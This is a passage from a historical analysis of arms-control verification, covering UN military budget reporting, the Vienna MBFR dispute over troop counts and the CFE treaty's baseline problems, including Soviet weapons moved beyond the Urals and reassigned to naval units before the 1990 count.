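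The UN experts' remedy was to value military goods at factor cost, meaning the market price minus indirect taxes and plus subsidies. If a tank costs 100 to make and the army pays 60 because the factory receives a subsidy of 40, the state must report 100. The rule is sound but hard to apply. Australia told the experts that its accounts used market prices and that figures net of taxes and subsidies were not readily available. It thought the distortion was probably small and suggested accepting market prices at first. That may have been reasonable for Australia, but it would have been a poor concession to a government that set prices itself.

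States can cut their military budgets by the same percentage without converting roubles into dollars, but they need a conversion to set a common ceiling or to judge whether a cut leaves two states in balance. A UN expert group that reported in 1982 found exchange rates inadequate for this. Its successors explained in 1985 that governments sometimes fix the rates themselves, and that market rates fluctuate with capital flows unrelated to the cost of an army.

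The experts recommended purchasing-power parities, which compare what each currency buys at home. If the same bundle of soldiers' pay, fuel and equipment costs 200 roubles in one country and 400 dollars in another, the parity is two dollars to the rouble, regardless of the exchange rate. The 1985 group calculated military parities for 1982 from data that a few states supplied, and extended them back to 1980 and 1981. It found that military prices moved differently from civilian ones, so an ordinary price index would have been inaccurate. According to UNODA, the United Nations never put these calculations into regular use.

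### The expert reports and the standard form

Governments disagreed for decades about whether to cut military budgets before working out how to compare them. In 1958 Jules Moch, the French representative, proposed that financial experts compare the major powers' budgets, agree on a uniform way of presenting them and look for ways to verify the figures. Soviet delegates regarded such studies as a way of avoiding disarmament. In 1964 they pointed out that the League of Nations had spent years working out how states could submit comparable budgets, and war had still broken out. They were willing to discuss control once there was an agreement to reduce budgets.

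The history of the League shows that good accounts do not produce an agreement by themselves, but not that states can do without them. A party that signs before discussing the counting rules has promised 10 per cent of a number that the other side can still choose.

The expert group set up by resolution 3093 B reported in 1974 and sided with those who wanted to measure military budgets before cutting them. It concluded that states could not negotiate reductions until they agreed on the scope and content of those budgets. They would also need common standards of measurement and ways to verify compliance.

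A year after calling for the cut, the UN General Assembly had settled little about it. A draft resolution in the Assembly's *Reduction of the Military Budgets of States Permanent Members* (1974) invited governments to say what "military budgets" should mean, what percentage would be advisable and which other states should take part.

In 1976 a second group defined military activities as those that create armed force "intended for application mainly against external forces". It divided spending on them into five categories: personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement, construction, and research and development. The group also listed activities that might substitute for these, such as paramilitary forces, civil defence and military aid to other countries. It arranged all of this in a standard form that broke down each type of cost by the part of the forces that incurred it.

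A form of this kind makes off-budget transfers harder because it covers a state's spending on military research, whichever ministry pays. If the science ministry takes over a weapons laboratory, the cost stays in the research line, so a state that reports honestly cannot lower its total by reorganising its ministries. A government that wants to hide the cost has to leave it out of a category that plainly covers it.

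Nineteen states replied when the United Nations asked for comments, and five of them seemed to think the form did not apply to them. Several others warned that it would be hard to complete. The US federal government lacked full figures for civil defence because state and local authorities paid for part of it. Finland thought so much detail was excessive for small countries and would not necessarily make the figures more reliable. Venezuela pointed out that no international body could enforce the system, so it would depend on the good faith of the states supplying the figures.

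Fourteen states took part in a trial of the reporting form, according to the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1981). None of them belonged to the Soviet bloc, so the trial left out the economies whose accounts were hardest to compare. The panel in charge nevertheless judged the form practical, and the General Assembly adopted it on 12 December 1980 in resolution 35/142 B.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Reduction of Military Budgets* recommended that every member state report its military spending once a year, beginning by 30 April 1981. It called for further study of how to compare spending between countries and years, and how to verify an agreed reduction.

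The group that took up verification reported in 1982 that inspectors would have to check physical things, such as the numbers of soldiers and weapons, as well as economic data. This made Moscow's argument much less appealing, because a budget limit that others could trust would need both an audit of the accounts and the intrusive counting it was supposed to avoid.

The Soviet bloc declined to use the form for most of the 1980s. In the UN Disarmament Commission, diplomats spent ten years drafting principles for an agreement to freeze or reduce military budgets. By 1986 they had agreed on nearly everything except a paragraph on openness and comparable data. Western states regarded widespread use of the form as a precondition for negotiations, but the Soviet Union wanted to negotiate without it. In November 1989 the Assembly attached the unfinished principles to a resolution as guidelines, over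 Western objections. It took no further steps towards an agreed cut.

At the same session, Britain introduced a resolution on military openness that it had written with the Soviet Union, which had now accepted the reporting form. Reporting had been meant to support the promised budget cuts, but by then governments saw it as a way to build confidence without requiring any cuts.

Few states have ever reported regularly. A 1987 United Nations document lists 24 countries that had sent figures that year, 22 of them on the form. UNODA puts the number at about 30 a year through most of the 1990s. It rose in the 2000s, when the UN ran regional workshops to encourage reporting, and fell again in the early 2010s. A review group that met in 2017 was mainly worried about the decline.

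The system, called the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures since 2011, has also become less demanding. Since 2017 the Assembly has allowed states to submit a single figure for all their military spending. This option may persuade more governments to take part, but a single total cannot show whether a state has moved spending on research, weapons or pensions to another ministry's budget.

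## Troops in Central Europe: sixteen years without an agreed starting count

The UN experts who studied military budgets concluded in 1982 that inspectors would have to count soldiers as well as money. By then NATO, the American-led alliance, and the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led rival, had been negotiating in Vienna for nine years without agreeing on a starting count of soldiers. The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened on 30 October 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty.

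According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the area covered by the talks comprised West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on the Western side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Eastern side. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Canada also had troops there and would share the obligations. The Western count included active-duty soldiers and airmen but not sailors, reservists or civilians. France had troops in West Germany but took no part. Hungary's status remained unresolved, which left out some 40,000 Soviet soldiers, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*.

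### Equal cuts or equal forces

In November 1973 the East proposed that each side cut its forces by about 17 per cent in three annual stages. The West proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground soldiers on each side. As a first step, the United States would withdraw 29,000 men and the Soviet Union 68,000 men with 1,700 tanks.

The two designs reflected a disagreement about the starting position. Western governments put the Pact's ground forces at 925,000 and NATO's at 777,000, so equal percentage cuts would have preserved a Pact lead. Eastern governments replied that the two sides were already level, that an agreed count was therefore unnecessary, and that the Western demand for one was a delaying tactic.

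Even a percentage cut requires a starting total. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a volume chapter from the State Department's documentary series, records an offer that lacked one. In January 1976 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that the two superpowers make a first cut, on behalf of their alliances, of 2 or 3 per cent of all forces in the area. The next morning Kissinger asked what total the percentage applied to. Gromyko promised an answer soon, and Kissinger said he could not reply to the offer without one. American officials calculated from their own estimates that 2 per cent meant 23,000 Soviet soldiers. Based on the total that the Pact published five months later, it meant about 20,000.

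### The figures of 1976

On 10 June 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared 987,300 men in the area, 805,000 in ground forces and 182,300 in air forces. The total was only a few thousand above NATO's own declared strength and 174,700 below NATO's estimate of the Pact's strength. According to Brady, air forces accounted for 17,700 of the 174,700 difference. That leaves 157,000 ground soldiers in dispute and puts NATO's estimate of the Pact's ground forces at 962,000.

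| Ground soldiers, January 1976 | Pact, by its own count | Pact, by NATO's estimate | NATO, with French troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 805,000 | 962,000 | 791,000 |
| To withdraw under a ceiling of 700,000 | 105,000 | 262,000 | 91,000 |
| To withdraw under a 17 per cent cut | 137,000 | 164,000 | 134,000 |

The ceiling would have required the East to withdraw two and a half times as many troops by NATO's estimate as by its own figures. The same dispute changed the withdrawal by only 27,000 troops under the percentage cut, so the East had little reason to worry about the data while it was arguing for percentages.

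In June 1978 the East accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that the West accepted the Eastern figures. The concession was smaller than it appeared, because by its own count the Pact would now have to withdraw 105,000 ground soldiers, 32,000 fewer than under its original proposal.

NATO's count also had a scope problem. Kissinger told Gromyko in September 1976 that France refused to be part of the numbers, and that December the West presented a figure of 731,000 ground soldiers that left out the French. The Soviet negotiator noticed the omission immediately. Using 731,000 instead of the 791,000 in the table would have cut NATO's required reduction from 91,000 to 31,000. It would also have undermined the Eastern claim of equality, since the Pact's 805,000 was 74,000 more than NATO had without France.

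### Why the counts differed

The simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that the East lied. It had a motive, and its total was suspiciously close to NATO's. It also refused to explain how it had counted until the West presented comparable figures, and later resisted giving numbers for individual divisions. In 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, which showed that the largest discrepancies were in the Soviet and Polish forces. An update in 1980 left a gap of about 150,000 troops.

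Evidence from inside the Warsaw Pact is suggestive but indirect. Mastny and Byrne (2005) print the record of a meeting in the late 1980s at which Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, discussed publishing new force figures. He told his allies that the numbers had to be exact because others would check them on the spot: "We can no longer hide anything." The remark implies that hiding things had once been possible, but it does not show that anyone falsified the 1976 figures.

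Different counting rules could explain much of the gap even if no entry was false. The West counted everyone in an army uniform as a ground soldier, while the East counted only people whose work normally belonged to ground forces. Suppose 100 uniformed conscripts repair roads in Poland while civilians at a West German firm do the same job. The Western rule would add 100 soldiers to the Pact's total, and the Eastern rule would add none.

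The Eastern objection had some merit when judging which side was stronger in a war, but the Western rule was better for checking a limit. An inspector can see whether someone wears a uniform more easily than he can establish what that person does all year.

The timing of the Eastern rule is the best evidence against it. According to an American memorandum of May 1976, Pact negotiators had earlier seemed to agree that the talks should cover all active-duty personnel. They then withdrew their draft definition and argued for excluding soldiers in schools, clubs and institutes, as well as soldiers whose jobs were done by civilians in NATO. American officials expected the Pact to follow with figures based on these exclusions, and it presented its total a few weeks later. The East may well have chosen the rule for the total it would produce, then counted honestly under it.

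Part of the argument was about which soldiers to count as air force. In December 1973, CIA analysts and their military counterparts moved East German anti-aircraft missile troops from the ground total to the air total, which lowered the count of East German ground forces by about 10,000 (CIA, 1973). Such reclassification could explain a gap in one category, but not the difference of 174,700 between the combined totals.

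Western intelligence could also have been wrong, as it had been recently. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had at least 70,000 more ground soldiers in the area than it had thought, about 460,000 instead of 390,000. Kissinger's staff complained that the data were "turning to jelly". One plan under discussion would have set a common ceiling on troops stationed outside their own countries. The new estimate raised the Soviet cut under this plan from 83,000 to 153,000, compared with 34,000 for the United States, and his staff thought it ridiculous to propose such unequal cuts. In December the estimate of the Pact's air forces also rose, from 112,000 to about 202,000.

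Although these errors had made the Pact look too small, others could have made it look too large. CIA (1972) analysts found that all Polish and Czechoslovak divisions were well below their wartime strength, although NATO assumed that most were ready for combat. Anyone who multiplied the number of divisions by their full strength would therefore count soldiers who would arrive only on mobilisation. Western governments also disagreed among themselves. An undated instruction in the CIA's files told American delegates to record their dissent if a NATO conference voted for materially higher Pact totals than it had accepted in June.

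*MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), an interagency paper that Hill sent to the White House, explains why the troops were hard to count. Intelligence agencies could not count them directly, so they identified units and inferred how many people served in each, much as analysts now infer a country's stock of AI chips from indirect evidence. The agencies knew the large combat formations fairly well but had low confidence in their figures for non-combat troops, who made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces.

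NATO placed about a quarter of its estimated 962,000 Eastern ground troops, or 240,000 men, in non-combat units. If mistakes about those units accounted for the whole gap of 157,000, almost two-thirds of those men did not exist. An error that large is hard to believe, but NATO could easily have been wrong by several tens of thousands, particularly since it had raised its estimate by 37,000 after 1973. If it had kept the original 925,000, the gap would have been about 120,000. The counting rules probably produced much of the gap and Western error some of it, but the East never gave enough detail for anyone to work out how much each contributed.

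### Inspecting the forces that remained

In December 1985 the Western governments stopped insisting on agreed data before the first withdrawals and proposed to rely instead on inspecting the forces that remained.

American officials had considered such a move two years earlier. Hill's paper compares keeping the old condition, postponing agreement on the data until after signature, and postponing it until after a first withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers. Under the third option, neither side would increase its forces for a fixed period after that withdrawal, and the two sides would settle the count during that time before reducing to the common ceiling.

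Each side would regularly declare the structure and strength of its forces, down to small units. Inspectors would visit some units, and observers would watch permanent crossing points through which all Soviet troops had to enter or leave. If the East declared 500 men at a barracks and inspectors found 700, the two sides could argue about that barracks without first reconciling totals of 805,000 and 962,000. American officials also thought the East might quietly send soldiers home before the inspectors arrived, to make its published figures true.

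The method had a serious weakness, because watching soldiers leave is much easier than establishing how many remain. The American agencies expected to confirm the withdrawal of large Soviet units with high confidence, but thought that inspection would only modestly improve their knowledge of the forces still there. A few extra men in each of many existing units could escape notice for months. Visits to a sample of units would provide evidence about the total, but a full count would have required access that neither side would have accepted.

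Inspection could not remove the need for a baseline either, even for a promise not to increase forces. In 1983 Britain suggested using Western data to set limits on the American and Soviet troops left after the first cut, which would have revived the dispute over troop numbers. A unit-by-unit declaration was better because inspectors could check each entry. But it required the East to hand over the same information that it accused the West of using the dispute as a pretext to seek.

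The East moved some way towards inspection in its draft treaty of June 1983, which accepted permanent crossing points with observers and some visits. But nearly all the measures would begin only after the reductions were complete, too late to check the starting count. Early in 1988 FAS, an association of American scientists, still described the talks as deadlocked over initial troop data and verification. According to Hansard, a British defence minister told Parliament the same year that the Pact had continued to withhold proper data and that his ministry was therefore using its own estimates.

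### Did the governments want a treaty?

The talks were useful to the West as long as they continued, even without an agreement. CIA (1970) analysts reported that European governments hoped the prospect of talks would delay unilateral American withdrawals. In Washington, Senator Mike Mansfield was leading a campaign to bring troops home, and the Nixon administration could answer that it should not withdraw them unilaterally when it might get Soviet withdrawals in return.

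The same reasoning appears in Hill's paper a decade later. American officials feared that an obvious deadlock would make the talks useless for resisting pressure from Congress, and that even a partial agreement would increase pressure to cut Western defence budgets. On that view, visible progress without a treaty was the most comfortable outcome.

Moscow had agreed to the talks in exchange for Western attendance at a broader conference on European security. Bluth, who worked in East German military archives, concludes that the Eastern side tried to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. For years the East demanded a separate limit for each country. If each NATO member had taken a proportional share of the alliance's 91,000 withdrawals, West Germany's share would have been about 45,000.

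The governments narrowed that disagreement. In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should supply more than half of its alliance's troops in the area, and the East proposed a similar rule in 1980. By the end of that year the East had also accepted the common ceiling in principle and apparently given up separate national limits. The data dispute continued after these compromises, which is good evidence that it was a real obstacle. A gap of 157,000 soldiers was larger than the total cut NATO would have had to make, and no Western government could sensibly have ignored it when agreeing to equal ceilings.

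The disputed count was a much weaker reason for refusing a small first step. By 1980 both sides were proposing to withdraw 13,000 Americans. The West wanted 30,000 Soviet soldiers to leave in return, and the East offered 20,000 on top of the 20,000 it said it had already withdrawn. Observers could have watched those units leave without knowing the total, but the West made the first withdrawal conditional on agreeing the count. Western officials reasonably objected that American troops might never return if the next stage failed, but this was a judgement about political risk.

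The data dispute explains why the two alliances never reached a common ceiling, but not why they failed to agree on anything. After December 1985 the West no longer required agreed figures before a first withdrawal, yet three more years produced no treaty. For most of the period, neither alliance needed a result badly enough to accept the other's terms on counting and inspection. A war-gaming essay hosted by FAS describes the talks as "endless negotiations that were not seriously intended to succeed", which overstates the case for some participants. Britain, for example, argued in 1983 that withdrawing 25,000 American and 60,000 Soviet soldiers would be worthwhile whatever happened next.

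The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* objected to using manpower as the unit, arguing that tanks and aircraft did more to destabilise the balance. On 30 January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published new figures for forces across Europe. An American official called them "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. The two alliances were about to open new negotiations, which led to a treaty limiting tanks and other heavy weapons. A European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the new figures would probably not be crucial to the talks. He said NATO had once wanted a statistical baseline but now cared more about agreeing on limits for each category.

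## Tanks moved east of the Urals before the 1990 count

The new talks opened in Vienna in March 1989. After sixteen years of disagreement about troop numbers, the two alliances negotiated over weapons and settled on the same ceilings for both, so they no longer had to accept each other's starting figures before setting limits. But the starting count still determined how much each state had to destroy, and during the negotiations the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 weapons out of the area where weapons would be counted.

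### Equal ceilings from the Atlantic to the Urals

Sixteen NATO members and six Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles (such as troop carriers), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The limits applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so they did not cover North America or Soviet territory in Asia.

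The two sides did not agree even on the definition of a tank until June 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, part of a Senate report on the treaty, NATO first proposed a minimum weight of 26 tonnes, which would have left out some light tanks. The two sides settled on 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres.

The table shows the ceilings beside the holdings each alliance declared at signature, as listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections.

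| | Ceiling for each alliance | Pact holdings | Pact must eliminate | NATO holdings | NATO must eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,949 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,631 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 2,334 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,736 | 0 |
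| Total | 78,800 | 113,166 | 34,665 | 87,839 | 12,914 |

NATO's reductions are larger than the ceilings required because its members chose lower limits for themselves. Most of the weapons it had to eliminate came from the former East German army, which a united Germany had inherited.

Each state also had its own ceilings. No state could hold much more than a third of what the two alliances were allowed together, which limited the Soviet Union to 52,975 weapons. Each state's reduction liability depended on the holdings it declared for 19 November 1990. The state had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy the surplus, or in some cases convert it, and inspectors from other states could watch. It did not have to destroy or convert weapons that had left the area before the count.

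### A surprise in the data books

On 18 November, the day before the signing, officials from each country laid out books listing units, locations and weapons on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, and delegates went around collecting copies. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, many delegates concluded within days that the Soviet Union had declared far too little.

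The Soviet Union's own figures for its ground weapons west of the Urals show how fast they had fallen.

| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall since July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 50% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 49% |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 55% |

American officials told President George Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the declaration. They thought the missing items included 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 aircraft.

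Soviet diplomats replied that the army had moved, destroyed or converted the equipment. The final Soviet account, which the Bush administration passed on to the Senate, listed 57,300 items moved beyond the Urals, another 10,900 destroyed, and 8,900 troop carriers modified into a version that the treaty did not limit. These total 77,100, close to the fall of 77,910 in the table. The figures match less closely than these totals suggest, because the November declaration also left out about 5,500 weapons that Moscow said were exempt, and new weapons may have entered service after 1988.

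The diplomats also said nobody should have been surprised. The chief of the Soviet general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October. On 13 October Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had sent James Baker, the American secretary of state, a letter with detailed figures.

The letter helped resolve most of the dispute. In January 1991, according to the same history at the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. Most of the missing weapons were east of the Urals, as Moscow had said.

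Western officials still had some reason to feel misled. In early October Shevardnadze had told reporters that the Soviet Union would have about 76,000 ground weapons in the area at the end of the year. The November declaration was about 12,000 lower. Even after Moscow corrected its data and agreed to count most of the weapons it had called exempt, the total was about 8,000 below his figure.

### Fewer places to inspect

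The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. The treaty allowed inspectors to visit declared sites, such as regiments and depots, and set the number of inspections each state had to accept as a percentage of its sites. The number of Soviet sites had dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, although the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told his colleagues in early October to expect 1,600. Soviet diplomats explained that many support units had given up all their treaty weapons and no longer counted as sites.

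In the first 120 days, each state had to accept visits to 20 per cent of its sites. The Soviet Union received 180 inspections for its roughly 900 sites, whereas 1,500 sites would have meant 300. American officials responded in written answers to senators, now held by the Federation of American Scientists, that fewer sites meant more equipment at each, so inspectors would see more per visit.

They were right that the loss was tolerable. Experts cited in the Senate report estimated that about 11 inspections would detect a 20 per cent discrepancy at declared sites with 90 per cent confidence, and the treaty provided for many times that number. More visits to declared sites would not have helped find weapons hidden elsewhere.

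### Why the move was legal and what it saved

The Bush administration accepted that the move beyond the Urals did not violate the treaty, because the weapons had left before anyone signed it. It worried that the weapons could form a reserve just outside the treaty area or strengthen Soviet forces in Asia. Some governments called the move a circumvention but could not point to a rule it broke.

The transfer greatly reduced the Soviet obligation. After Moscow corrected its data in February 1991, its liability for ground weapons was 7,575 tanks, 9,890 armoured vehicles and 763 artillery pieces, or 18,228 in all. Under the same ceilings, the July 1988 figures would have produced a liability of about 95,500, more than five times as much. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990), published five days before the signing, reported that NATO had expected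 the Soviet Union to destroy about 80,000 pieces of equipment.

The difference is greatest for artillery. Moscow sent 25,000 pieces east and then had 763 to eliminate.

| Moved beyond the Urals | Into storage | To military units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 8,400 | 8,000 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 4,700 | 11,200 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 23,400 | 1,600 | 25,000 |
| Total | 36,500 | 20,800 | 57,300 |

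Some of these withdrawals had a legitimate explanation. In December 1988, before the talks began, Mikhail Gorbachev had promised the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces from its forces in Europe by the end of 1990. Western governments had welcomed the promise. The Soviet Union was also bringing its troops home from Eastern Europe, under agreements with governments there that wanted them to leave.

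But Gorbachev's promise accounts for only about half of the fall in tanks and less than a third of the fall in artillery. Soviet officials gave other reasons, among them a shortage of storage space west of the Urals and too few plants in the area to destroy weapons by the treaty's deadline. In citing the shortage of plants, they came close to admitting that they moved weapons to avoid having to destroy them. The pace also suggests a rush to beat the count, and Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, compared the withdrawal to the "Oklahoma land rush". Declared ground holdings fell by a further 11,600 between August and November 1990, though reassigned units may explain part of that.

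An earlier baseline date would have prevented most of this. The July 1988 figures were available, but they would have been hard to use, because the parties did not agree on what a tank was until June 1990 and no inspector could go back to count what had been in Soviet depots two years before. The parties could instead have extended the area to the Pacific. Moscow would then have had good grounds to ask for inspections in the United States and Canada, which the treaty left out. (A limit that counted AI chips only within a country's borders would leave the same gap.)

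### American tanks in the Gulf and Czechoslovak exports

The United States also moved 836 tanks out of Europe shortly before the count, for the coming war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It gave 220 older ones to allies in the Persian Gulf and sent 616 modern ones to its own forces. It did not plan to return any of them to Europe, but it committed to count all 836 as if they had still been there on 19 November, so that NATO's reduction liability would not fall.

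This was the right way to treat a transfer that an owner makes for other reasons just before a baseline date. It also placed little burden on NATO. The 836 tanks were about a twentieth of the number that Moscow had sent east, and NATO could meet its obligations easily because the treaty let members of an alliance pass weapons to one another. The United States could give its tanks to an ally, which would then destroy older ones. By October 1991 NATO planned to transfer 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armoured vehicles and 180 artillery pieces in this way, so it would meet its ceilings with a more modern force.

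Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria found a different way to reduce their liabilities. Weapons awaiting export did not count towards the ceilings, so both governments sharply increased their export plans between signature and the deadline for corrections 90 days later. Czechoslovakia intended to sell some 5,560 items, about half as many as it had declared in November, including about 300 tanks for Syria. Bulgaria intended to sell 1,326.

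The exemption applied only if the exports were consistent with the state's "normal practices", and the United States and other parties objected that these exports were not. The rule behind that objection was weak. According to the American government's analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a state had to explain an unusually high number of exempt items only if it reported such a number in more than two successive annual exchanges. A government could complete a single large sale before it had to explain anything. Exports at least permanently remove weapons from the seller's control, unlike a move to a depot in Siberia, though the weapons may end up in a more dangerous place.

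### Army divisions in the navy

The November data also showed that the Soviet Union had transferred three motor rifle divisions (army infantry with armoured vehicles) to its naval forces. It had set up new coastal defence units and claimed that their equipment did not count. It made the same claim about the equipment of its naval infantry (marines) and its Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate its land-based nuclear missiles, and about a few civil defence vehicles.

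| Held by | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

These weapons were still west of the Urals, and they numbered less than a tenth of those the Soviet army had moved east. Yet this smaller move was the one that stopped ratification, because the other 21 signatories regarded it as contrary to the treaty.

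They relied on Article III, under which every weapon in the five categories within the area counts unless one of seven exceptions applies. Weapons don't count if they are still in manufacture, used only for research, part of a historical collection, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or crossing the area for no more than seven days. Light armoured vehicles and some helicopters are also exempt if they belong to internal security forces. None of the exceptions mentions a navy. According to the American analysis, a state claiming an exemption had to prove it. The Dutch government told its parliament that the article expressly required states to count such equipment.

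The Soviet Union argued that naval forces lay outside the treaty. The mandate for the talks had excluded them, mainly because NATO did not want to negotiate over its fleets. Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, told American negotiators in December 1990 that the equipment might come under a future treaty on naval forces. The Soviet Union also argued that the rocket troops' vehicles fell under the exception for internal security because they guarded missile bases.

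The argument about the mandate was not absurd, but it fits badly with the rest of the agreement. The parties had negotiated a separate declaration that allowed each alliance up to 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the treaty's limits. They capped the number partly to stop the Soviet Union from relabelling air force planes as naval ones. If naval equipment had been exempt automatically, they would not have needed a declaration to exempt these aircraft. The claim for the rocket troops was stronger, since guarding missile bases is plausibly internal security work.

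The practical objection was more serious than the legal one. If a state could exempt a tank by assigning it to the navy, the ceilings would limit only the weapons it chose to leave in the army. American officials told the Senate that the limits would have been "virtually meaningless" if the Soviets had succeeded.

James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, told Yazov that the United States would accept the Soviet reading "over my dead body". In February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left out the disputed equipment, and Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

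### The settlement of June 1991

The deadlock lasted until late May, when Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new terms. Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, agreed on the main points in Lisbon on 1 June, and the Soviet Union presented two statements in Vienna on 14 June.

The legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) left the disputed equipment in its new units but capped it at the declared numbers. The Soviet government agreed to count the naval infantry and coastal defence weapons towards its ceilings and, to make room for them, to cut its holdings by another 3,738 items: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.

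To meet this obligation, the Soviet Union would destroy or convert 1,493 items in the treaty area under the usual rules. It could withdraw another 1,492 beyond the Urals if it destroyed or converted the same number there. It would modify the remaining 753, all troop carriers, so that they no longer counted.

The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles did not count towards the ceilings, but their number could not grow. American experts accepted this partly because they wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded if the country became unstable. Naval and coastal units were also exempt from routine inspections. Other states could request a challenge inspection, but the Soviet Union could refuse it.

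Neither side gave up its legal position. Moscow regarded the limits on its naval units as a new promise, while the other parties thought the treaty had imposed them from the start. But the Soviet Union agreed that in future it would count all equipment in the five categories, whichever organisation held it, unless the treaty or its statement provided otherwise. Senators Joseph Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms would have preferred to make American ratification conditional on Moscow accepting the correct reading. The compromise seems to have been good enough, because it restored the numbers and closed the loophole. Hansard (1991) records a British minister telling Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice comply with the limits".

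In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert, by the end of 1995, at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces from the equipment already beyond the Urals. The promise was political and had no legal force. The government also promised not to store the withdrawn weapons in sets that military units could use at short notice. Other states would have no right to inspect the destruction, so Moscow promised to leave enough evidence in the open for satellites to see.

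The promise covered 14,500 items, a quarter of what had gone east. It included 37 per cent of the tanks and 28 per cent of the artillery, but only 9 per cent of the armoured vehicles. The other signatories had regained part of an obligation that the treaty could no longer impose.

### Was the declaration false?

Some senators thought that the Soviet Union had also lied about what remained in the area on 19 November. A critique printed in the report of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee argued that the Soviet Union had failed to declare about 18,000 items. The executive branch put the total Soviet reduction obligation at 19,670 items, including aircraft. Adding the 18,000 would raise it to 37,670, so if the critique was right, the false baseline cut the obligation almost in half.

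The critics proposed calculating the liability from American intelligence. They pointed out that under the treaty each state was responsible for its own data, and that receiving the data did not mean accepting it. They also relied on the general legal principle that a party should not profit from its own false statement.

The evidence for the figure of 18,000 was much weaker than the arithmetic behind it. Woolsey told the committee that about 800 aircraft and 800 ground weapons had clearly been in the area but had not been declared. Moscow replied that the aircraft were old and did not meet the treaty's definition. Woolsey added that there was some evidence of further items, "in the very low thousands", that the Soviet army had not moved or destroyed in time. Analysts could see when equipment arrived at depots in the east, and about 3,000 pieces had arrived late enough that they might still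 have been west of the Urals on the day of the count. The critics themselves called the evidence conclusive for only about 4,000 of the 18,000.

| Undeclared items assumed | Soviet liability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,670 | – |
| 1,600 | 21,270 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 23,670 | 20% |
| 18,000 | 37,670 | 92% |

The declaration was probably inaccurate by a few thousand items. Kerr believed the Soviet figures reflected what Moscow intended to have in the area once the treaty took effect. A government that declares its planned numbers as a current count has given a false baseline, even if it carries out the plan a few weeks later. The larger claim can't be ruled out, and the Senate report concluded that nobody would ever be able to confirm it.

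Using American intelligence as the baseline would also have been a problem, because Moscow could hardly have accepted a duty to destroy weapons based on secret estimates that changed so much. The estimate of the gap had been as high as 40,000 in November 1990, and by the following year officials and critics cited figures from a few thousand to 18,000. The committee chose a more modest condition, under which the United States would keep asking for clarification and would seek further reductions if the president determined that a state had held more than it declared.

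Even if the critics were right, the alleged false count would have saved Moscow less than a third as many weapons as the lawful move. Even perfectly accurate data would not have brought back the 57,300 items beyond the Urals.

### What the successor states destroyed

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent from the Soviet Union in 1991, before the treaty took effect. They chose not to join, and the parties removed them from the treaty area. That could have taken about 3,800 Soviet weapons in those countries out of the count. In October the parties agreed that all Soviet equipment there on or after 19 November 1990 would still count towards the Soviet liability.

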